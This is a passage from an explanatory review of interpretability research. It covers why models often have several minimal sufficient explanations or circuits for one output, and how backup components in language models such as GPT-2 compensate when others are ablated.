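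Even a proof that a feature is irrelevant applies to only one output. On a document with D but neither B nor C, the only minimal set is {D}, so B is irrelevant, though B affects the model's output on other documents. Capdevielle and Cifuentes separately define a feature as "useful" if changing it would change the output for at least one possible input.

### Several explanations of one image

Experiments with photos give some idea of how often a trained network's output has more than one minimal set. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photos into 49 patches. They looked for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence when the rest of the photo was blank or blurred. Their search kept up to 15 promising groups at a time and added patches to each until it met that threshold. About 80% of the photos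 had such a group with ten patches or fewer.

Chockler and colleagues built a tool called MULTEX on the responsibility map from ReX. It reveals a small circle of the photo at a random position, then enlarges the circle or moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility until the original classification returns. It trims the unneeded pixels, repeats the search from other positions and discards sets that overlap too much. The results depend heavily on what counts as a separate explanation:

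| Study and network | Requirement | Photos with more than one set |
|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues, VGG | 90% of confidence, no shared patches | 18% |
| Shitole and colleagues, VGG | 90% of confidence, one shared patch allowed | At least 31% |
| Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 | 90% of confidence, no overlap | 48% |
| Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 | Same top class, no overlap | 92% |

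*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports about 30% with one shared patch, using 5,000 photos. The 2020 paper also reports averages of about two and five sets per photo, which are hard to reconcile with its percentages.

With no limit on overlap, the numbers rise further. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) found averages between 6.8 and 12.6 sets per photo for 13 networks. Transformers that had not been trained to imitate another network tended to have fewer and larger sets, and their confidence fell gradually as patches were removed. In one of them, an average of 7,268 smaller groups of patches per photo still kept at least half the original confidence, compared with 330 in VGG19, an older convolutional network. The paper calls this gradual behavior compositional,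 and it calls a network disjunctive if it can reach a confident answer from any of several small groups.

All these figures are rough. Limits on overlap and on the search lower them, while blank or blurred backgrounds may raise them, since sets found that way need not have mattered in the original photo. The same doubt applies to the most striking example from MULTEX, in which ResNet50 labels a photo of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sets show parts of the racket, but a third shows only part of the player's shorts, with slightly higher confidence (0.25 against about 0.23). A tool that stopped after one set could have missed the shorts.

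Seeing several sets seems to help people. Shitole and colleagues asked 100 participants which of two partly covered versions of a photo the network would classify more confidently. Participants answered correctly more often with a graph of several sufficient sets than with an ordinary heatmap, though they took longer. The graph also showed how confidence fell as patches were removed from each set, and this helped participants more than seeing the sets alone. The researchers warn that simply showing users many sets can overwhelm them.

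### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

Another approach is to return one set but demand more of it. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure two gaps for a set S:

- The sufficiency gap is the distance between the original prediction and the average prediction when S is fixed and the other features vary.
- The necessity gap is the distance between the average prediction when S varies and the rest is fixed, and the average prediction when everything varies.

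They then look for a small set that minimizes

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

With α = 1, this is a search for a sufficient set, and with α = 0, for a necessary one. "Necessary" here describes a whole set whose removal leaves the model with no useful information, rather than a feature that belongs to every minimal set. The paper also proves that minimizing the combined gap maximizes a lower bound on a Shapley value when S and the remaining features are treated as two players.

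On the screening document, with absent features as the baseline, {D} has no sufficiency gap but fails the necessity test, because B and C keep the flag up when D is removed. {D, B} and {D, C} each pass both tests, because either pair raises the flag on its own and removing it clears the flag. Requiring both properties therefore adds one of the backup features to the explanation but still leaves out the other.

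Bharti and colleagues tried the method on a linear regression and an income classifier, each with ten features, and the selected features changed considerably as α moved from 0 to 1. In brain scans with several hemorrhages, the sufficient sets highlighted one or two of them but never all, while the necessary sets included at least part of every one. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could conclude that the network had missed a hemorrhage. In one scan, hiding the necessary set lowered the prediction to about 0.64, which is what the network returns for an average image. Hiding the necessary set therefore removes what the scan added to the prediction, but does not necessarily reverse the diagnosis.

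In photos of smiling celebrities, the sufficient set was the smile, and the necessary set added mainly the dimples and eyes. When the researchers fixed everything except the smile and let an image generator fill in the gap, it kept producing smiles, and the classifier kept detecting them. They conclude that the rest of the face contains important features. But the generator may have inferred the smile from the eyes and dimples, and the classifier may have used only the generated smile. The experiment shows that these regions carry information about smiling, but not that the classifier uses them.

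### When one good reason is enough

It is reasonable to defend short explanations on the grounds that a user needs one good reason, not a full list. Fernandes and Rocha argue that smaller explanations are easier to communicate and act on. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, treat size as a measure of how much extraneous information an explanation contains. That works for features like E, which play no part, but less well for B and C, which are extraneous only as long as D is present.

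The defense succeeds when the user wants to know what guarantees a decision. In the small loan model, an approved applicant who learns that income and debt are sufficient can spend all their savings without losing the approval, and doesn't need to know the other sets. The defense also succeeds when one bad reason is enough to reject a model. If a bank's rule refuses anyone from a certain district, a sufficient set containing only the district proves it.

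This defense fails for someone who wants to overturn a decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. The explanation {missed payment} is correct, but clearing the debt will not get the applicant a loan. By the duality in the previous section, a successful change has to break every minimal sufficient set, so knowing one set is not enough to plan the change. The defense also fails for anyone who wants to establish that a feature played no part, or to predict how the model will behave when part of the input changes, as the participants in the photo study had to do.

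There is little evidence about which kind of explanation people prefer. Camburu and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which three people with scores of 5, 4 and 0 earned money as a group according to the highest score. Participants divided the credit as 3, 2 and 0, which matches the Shapley values, whereas a minimal sufficient set would contain only the top scorer. But the study's report omits the number of participants and their instructions, and dividing money is a different task from explaining a decision.

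A tool can give a short explanation and still report how much it leaves out. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that returns a ranked list of minimal sufficient conditions, along with the list's coverage, which is the share of cases with the same output in which at least one listed condition holds. Suppose every combination of present and absent features is equally likely. In the screening model, {D} then covers 80% of the flagged documents, and adding {B, C} raises the coverage to 100%. In the fraud filter, a single set of ten signs covers only 0.17% of the blocked payments.

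## Redundancy inside networks: several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the network can still do the task. If it can, the circuit is a sufficient set of components or connections. One behaviour can have several sufficient circuits, just as one output can have several minimal sufficient sets of inputs.

Searching for a circuit is usually less thorough than testing one. A network has too many combinations of components to try them all, so many methods ablate one component or connection at a time and keep those that affect the behaviour.

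### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that a search that ablates neurons one at a time is a form of the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The test fails when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together and either rock would have broken it alone, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Similarly, if two neurons are each enough to produce an output, ablating just one changes nothing, so the search finds neither.

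This can happen even when effects are a matter of degree. Suppose two neurons each add 8 to the input of a third, whose activation is 1/(1 + e^−(input − 4)). With both neurons active, the third neuron's activation is almost exactly 1. Ablating one lowers it to 0.98, and ablating both lowers it to 0.02. A search that ignores effects below 5% would discard both neurons, although together they account for nearly all of the activation.

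Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a search that misses some components in exchange for speed would keep missing the same kinds of information. Backup components, which become important only after another component is removed, are easier to find than simultaneous causes. A researcher can look for backups by ablating what the search has already found and searching again, but it isn't clear where to look for simultaneous causes.

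In 2024 this worry was partly theoretical. Researchers had found backup components in language models and much evidence of general redundancy, but Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large model. Contributions in a neural network often add up, in which case each component makes a measurable difference and a search can find it.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

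Researchers can learn more from testing single components if they combine *noising* and *denoising*, as Mueller recommends. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, on which the model does not give the answer. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one component's activation from the normal run.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this combination to sort the parts of a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates. For two components that feed into a third, the idealized results are:

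| Gate | Noise one component | Restore one component |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output disappears | Output stays absent |
| OR | Output stays | Output returns |
| ADDER | Output falls partway | Output returns partway |

Noising alone finds the members of an AND gate and misses those of an OR gate. Denoising alone does the reverse.

Both tests can miss an input to nested gates if they measure only the final output. The screening model raises a flag for D, or for B and C together. Noising B leaves the flag up because of D, and restoring B alone does not raise it because C is missing. In the first of the two screening networks, an inner unit, R, combines B and C. Noising B turns R off, so a test that measures R instead of the flag detects B. In the second network, even measuring R does not reveal B's role, because D already keeps R off.

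Mueller also recommends looking at such local effects, and gives an example from the small language model Pythia-70M. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature (a concept represented inside the model) that promotes the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller then measured effects on this feature instead of on the model's output, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. However, a search for all local effects would return far more components than anyone could interpret.

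### Every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can try every combination. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then asked four questions, none of which had a unique answer:

- *Which part of the network does the task?* They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.
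- *What does that part compute?* On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates.
- *Which algorithm does the network run?* They tried two candidates. Both matched the network perfectly when the researchers swapped internal values between inputs and compared the results with the algorithm's predictions.
- *Where does the algorithm run?* They found 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and groups of neurons.

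As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms.

These counts overstate the number of real alternatives, because a circuit could count as perfect without being minimal. The screening document has ten sufficient sets but only two minimal ones, and many of the 85 circuits may similarly be larger versions of others. It is also unclear how the numbers carry over to language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, and a language model learns a vast number of tasks. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

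Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But as with inputs, that doesn't help an auditor who wants to show that something played no part.

### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can search a small group of neurons this way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, followed up on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

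The study used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first step alone (who is the main character?). A flip means that the model then preferred the answer to the first step, Simba, over the correct answer, Scar. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group:

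| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets' flips from the scores the model gave to the two answers, and did not check the text the model would have written.

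Each of the disjoint subsets can overturn the answer. They therefore correspond to minimal contrastive sets rather than minimal sufficient ones, and aren't two circuits that each support the answer. On a document with B and C but not D, for example, removing either B or C clears the flag because neither has a backup. Similarly, an answer is fragile if either of two separate groups of neurons can overturn it.

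The link with confidence fits this reading. Disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer had a small lead, and for 4 of the 13 where it had a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

The neurons mostly behaved like the ADDER gates above. Adding up their separate effects and reducing the total by about a fifth predicted the effect of a subset well. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed clearly from simple addition. Mueller expected this, but it is weak evidence that overdetermination is rare, because Yavuz selected neurons largely by their individual effects. A pair of neurons that fully compensated for each other would have been very unlikely to be selected.

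Another experiment in the study shows a different way to misjudge a group. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The model needed the neurons' signal, but their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there is no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other particular capital.

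### Two circuits with 4% of their connections in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for entire circuits that overlap as little as possible. They mostly used GPT-2, an early language model, and a standard task in which a sentence names two people and one gives something to the other. In "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", the model should prefer "Mary".

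Their method learns which of about 32,500 connections to keep. It rewards circuits that are small, that do the task with all other connections set to zero, and whose removal stops the full model from doing the task. After finding one circuit, the method searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On other tasks, pairs of circuits shared 5% to 11% of their connections and were at least 91% accurate.

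Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task and that, unlike backups, all of them are active in normal operation. If so, these circuits would be the simultaneous causes that nobody had demonstrated in 2024. But their own removal test makes this doubtful. If the two circuits worked independently, the model could still do the task after losing one of them. Yet removing either circuit from the full model lowers accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remain.

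The 96 shared connections may include some that both circuits need. In a flat model, every sufficient set must share a member with every set whose removal can change the output, and the same could be true here. Alternatively, the connections outside both circuits might interfere once one circuit is removed.

There is some evidence that the circuits share a core. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of 20 circuits for the task, only 11 appeared in all 20, but 20 random circuits of the same size would almost never share even one. When Chen and colleagues kept only an 11-connection core, the model still chose the right name over 90% of the time. The circuits also overlap more in their components than in their connections, so they differ partly in how the same components are connected.

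#### A circuit with three connections

A search within this core found a circuit with just three connections that reaches 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP layer (a block that processes each word separately), then to a late attention head (a component that copies information between words), and then to the output. When the search excluded these three connections, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy for the whole task. But when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order in which the names appear, the search did find good circuits without these connections, so they infer that no component is indispensable.

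The small circuit may not work in the way the full model does. It includes the connection that determines what the head copies, but not those that determine which words it copies from, so the head cannot select the right name. A head that suppresses every word it reads would still get most answers right, because the wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the right name once. GPT-2 contains heads that suppress words, so the circuit's answers may depend only on how often each name appears.

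Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Single ablations would therefore miss all three connections, as Mueller warned. The result is hard to explain if the connections matter only as a chain, since removing one should already break the chain. Some of the effect must involve other parts of the model.

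#### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap should exist. The theorem assumes that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores. Suppose that the top answer always leads the runner-up by at least γ, and that using a circuit instead of the full model changes every score by less than γ/2. The top answer then stays the same, because its lead shrinks by less than γ. If two circuits meet this condition and share few connections, the task has two very different circuits.

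The theorem assumes that such a pair exists. To show that it can, the proof counts circuits. If there are more circuits than distinguishable results, some circuits must have nearly the same result. With s connections chosen from E, the number of circuits is E!/(s!(E − s)!), while the number of distinguishable results is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest effect of any connection, δ is the tolerance, and D is the number of scores to match across all test prompts. To guarantee a pair with little overlap, the circuits must outnumber K by a wide margin.

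This condition is hard to meet. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and MLP layer, which makes 156 for GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than 2^156 circuits of any given size. K is at least 2^D, so with one score on each of 156 test prompts, K exceeds the number of circuits and the argument no longer guarantees anything. Even when the condition holds, the argument shows only that two circuits match each other, not that either matches the full model, which the theorem assumes separately. The case for multiple circuits therefore rests on the experiments.

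### Different circuits, one computation

Different connections can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a copying task. The model reads a random series of words, and when the first few words appear again, it has to supply the word that followed them the first time. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four bands from rarer to more common and a mixed control.

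They searched for circuits with ACDC, a popular method that goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one if the output hardly changes without it. Chen and colleagues had found that the circuit ACDC returns depends on the order in which it visits the attention heads within a layer. The result of the deletion algorithm for inputs depends on order in the same way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran three searches in each of five conditions on five Pythia models and collected 75 circuits. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits at first seemed to specialize in rare or common words. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 39% of their connections, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands.

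The connections that appeared in only one condition could not do the task by themselves. When added to the connections common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy in other bands by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. So connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

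A control experiment makes this negative result more convincing. The researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and checked by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected a difference in these models.

Another of their tests is less informative. They replaced the model's entire internal state at the final word with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the state at that point can already contain the answer, so the swap would succeed even if the model reached the two answers in different ways.

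A single mechanism can still contain a lot of redundancy. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The rest depended on connections that varied between searches, which suggests that many can substitute for one another. The overall mechanism may be the same each time, but parts of it behave like OR gates, and a single search finds only some of the alternatives.

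A common way to test circuits can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. The test then shows only that a much larger set of connections than the reported circuit is sufficient.

### How the choice of settings changes the circuit

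Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would give the same account of a model if a company had to file one under the European Union's AI Act. Mahale returns to GPT-2 and the task with two names, and varies seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation method and the measure of success, using only settings from published tools. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

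A fixed set of rules turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

Differences in circuit size explain part of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. For random circuits of the same size, the figure was 38.2%, so the search finds something real, but an auditor could hardly rely on it.

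Mahale also argues that these circuits are more than different versions of one mechanism, which is what the work of Bayat Makou and colleagues might suggest. Versions of one mechanism should get the same prompts right and wrong, but the circuits' agreement beyond chance was only 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits barely did the task. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time. We shouldn't expect circuits that are close to guessing to agree. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, but they made so few errors that we can learn little about the mechanism from those errors. By contrast, in Pythia models above 70 million parameters, every circuit in the copying study kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.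 Mahale's results show that standard settings can produce contradictory accounts, but not that GPT-2 has several working mechanisms.

### Circuits with proofs

Much of this disagreement arises because researchers test circuits on a limited number of prompts and ablation values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect a copy of the circuit to the full network and use software for verifying neural networks to prove that the outputs of the two never differ by more than a set tolerance over a whole range of values. One version of the proof covers every small change to the input. Another covers every value the ablated components could take for a given range of inputs.

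They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network that adds up six components with XOR. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂, and its output is always x₂. The components are:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

Each circuit in the table computes the right output:

| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
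| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

We can still remove v₂ and v₃ together from the locally minimal circuit, because their effects cancel out. Subset-minimal circuits correspond to minimal sufficient sets, and cardinally minimal circuits correspond to minimum-size sufficient sets.

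As with inputs, one pass of the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a working circuit. The toy network fails this condition, since {v₁} works and {v₁, v₂} does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if the range of inputs used for ablation includes the range on which the circuit has to work, and if any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as a possible state of the network. The second requirement is strong, because components that respond to the same input tend to vary together, and some mixtures never occur in practice.

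A monotonic test also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components such that no circuit can work if all of them are removed. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. The same duality links minimal sufficient and minimal contrastive sets of inputs. Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets with up to three members, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs the one-pass search found a circuit of this size, so that circuit had to be the smallest possible.

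Circuits found with proofs stay faithful much more often, even when they are similar in size to those found without proofs. On a network that classifies small color photos, the usual search took 0.23 seconds and found circuits with an average of 16 filters, but only 46.5% of them stayed faithful under small changes to the photo. The search with proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit and found circuits with an average of 19 filters, all of which stayed faithful. For handwritten digits, 19.2% of the circuits from the usual search stayed faithful. Across four datasets, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages stayed faithful when those components could take other values.

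So far, this works only for small vision networks of the kind used in verification contests. Current verification software cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The circuits in these experiments averaged about 5 to 66 neurons or filters.

Proving that a circuit is minimal does not rule out other minimal circuits. In the toy network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both provably subset-minimal, though they share no components.

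## Backup components that act only when another is removed

Removing a component from a network may change little because other components make up for the loss. The best-documented case is the two-name task from the previous section, in which GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers know which attention heads normally supply the name and which ones supply it when those heads are removed, so they often use this task to test methods for finding backups.

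### How GPT-2 small supplies the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the answer backward from the output. They measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. For each of the 144 attention heads, they replaced what the head sends directly to the output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how the margin changed. They then looked for earlier heads that influence the ones they had found. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and its main part works in three steps:

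1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Three name-movers, called the main heads here, do most of the copying. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

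To check whether they had missed any copies, Wang and colleagues removed all three main heads by setting them to their average activations. The margin fell by only 5%. They repeated the search in the model without these heads and found that heads that had previously contributed little now supplied most of the margin. They picked the eight with the largest effects, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and named them backup name-movers.

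Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like the main heads, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". Two of the eight are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the main heads and an earlier layer than the third. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and later heads can't affect earlier ones, so these two receive no input from any main head. Removing the main heads therefore leaves the output of these two unchanged and can only make them matter more relative to what is left.

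The usual test of a circuit, which removes everything outside it and compares its margin with the full model's, would not have revealed the backups. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that lower the right name's score. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. They therefore proposed a second test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. If a model has two separate circuits, either of which is enough on its own, a report that lists only one fails this test. The simpler circuit clearly failed. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but it was still incomplete, because a targeted search found combinations for which the margins differed by up to 3.09.

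### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads and used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

The researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output.

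Later layers partly compensated for the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they note that sometimes only one layer compensates and that the score still falls on average.

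Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But backups also appear in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so they can arise without it, although dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components and so favor networks that tolerate the damage. Researchers also disagree about whether an ablation switches the compensation on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation comes from an opposing effect already present in the intact model.

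### Eleven heads and half the margin

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the main heads and backups depend on each other. They used a single sentence template and set removed heads to zero, which gave an initial margin of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Separate effects, added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
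| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduces the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Judged by removal alone, the backups matter as much as the main heads, since removing either group reduces the margin by about 0.3. With all eleven removed, half of the margin remains, and the model still prefers the right name 71% of the time.

In the intact model, the three main heads directly add 2.52 to the margin, the eight backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. Once the main heads are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups' contribution has risen by about 1.1 and the other heads' by about 1.2, so the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation among the attention heads. Part of the other heads' gain probably comes from the two heads that lower the right name's score, because Wang and colleagues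 found that both lowered it less after the removal, and one began to raise it.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why scores for single components miss backups. It shows that a component's noising score (the loss from corrupting it in a normal run) equals its denoising score (the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run) plus an interaction term. For one input of an OR gate, the noising score is 0 and the denoising score is 1, so the interaction is −1 and cancels the input's whole effect. In GPT-2, negative interactions lower the backups' noising scores in the same way. Denoising scores instead miss the duplicate-token heads, scoring them close to zero, because these heads matter only when other heads are active too.

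### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Measuring components one at a time in the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Gong and colleagues consider three measurements of a component: its activation, the effect of a tiny change in that activation on the output, and the effect of removing the component. They prove that a model can have a main set of components and two others, b and n, that match on all three measurements, even though removing b changes the output once the main set is gone and removing n does not. Any score computed from these measurements must therefore rate b and n equally.

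A simplified version of their proof uses one main component, m. Each component is 1 when present and 0 when removed, and the output is

output = m + (1 − m) × b

The component n does not appear in the formula. With everything present, the output is 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.

| Measurement | b | n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of a tiny change, m present | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output when removed, m present | 0 | 0 |
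| Fall in output when removed, m gone | 1 | 0 |

The factor (1 − m) is zero while m is present, so changes to b don't affect the output. If m is removed, the output equals b.

The proposition covers only three measurements of single components on the inputs tested. The formula distinguishes b from n, so someone who could read it from the network's weights would know which was the backup. Testing an input on which m is inactive would also identify the backup. The proof shows that these measurements alone cannot establish that a component has no backup role.

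### Scoring components after the main set is gone

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, measures each component twice. For a main set S and a candidate u, the score is

score(u) = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

A dormant backup gets a high score because only the first term is large. An irrelevant component scores zero, and so does one equally important in both states. The method measures an effect as the variance of the changes in the model's scores for all possible next words, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each word. This calculation doesn't require the right answer.

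A second proposition shows that the change in the effect of removing a candidate is exactly the sum of the candidate's interactions with the main heads. With three main heads, a candidate has one interaction with each head, one with each pair and one with all three, which makes seven. Interactions in opposite directions can cancel in the sum. Measuring each interaction separately would take many combinations of removals, but conditional co-ablation needs 283 evaluations of the model for the 141 candidates in GPT-2, which took about six seconds.

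In the screening model's terms, this score measures *reserve*, not whether the component helped produce the output in the intact model.

#### Finding the eight backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance:

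| What the method measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the main heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (difference between the two states) | 0.941 |

The ranking is good, but it mixes the backups with many other heads. Only four of the eight backups are among its top eight heads, and about six are in the top 20.

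Other ways of ranking heads in the intact model do better than 0.665. Heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the main heads are often backups, and ranking heads by this correlation reaches 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name reaches 0.96, though this requires knowing how name-movers work. Neither result contradicts the proposition, because the first compares heads with one another and the second uses knowledge of the task. But they show that the real backups are much less hidden than b in the toy model.

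The labels might favor conditional co-ablation, since Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their effects after the main heads had been removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

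#### The analyst must supply the main set

The method cannot find the main set of heads, so the analyst must supply it. To see how much this choice matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. With these groups as the main set, the AUC for the known backups fell to about 0.40. This is good evidence that the method detects backups for particular heads and not just a general response to damage. It also means that an analyst who starts from the wrong heads will miss these backups.

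A partly correct main set is less of a problem. Using a single main head gave an AUC of 0.94, as good as using all three. Adding unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC gradually, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four.

#### Eight other models

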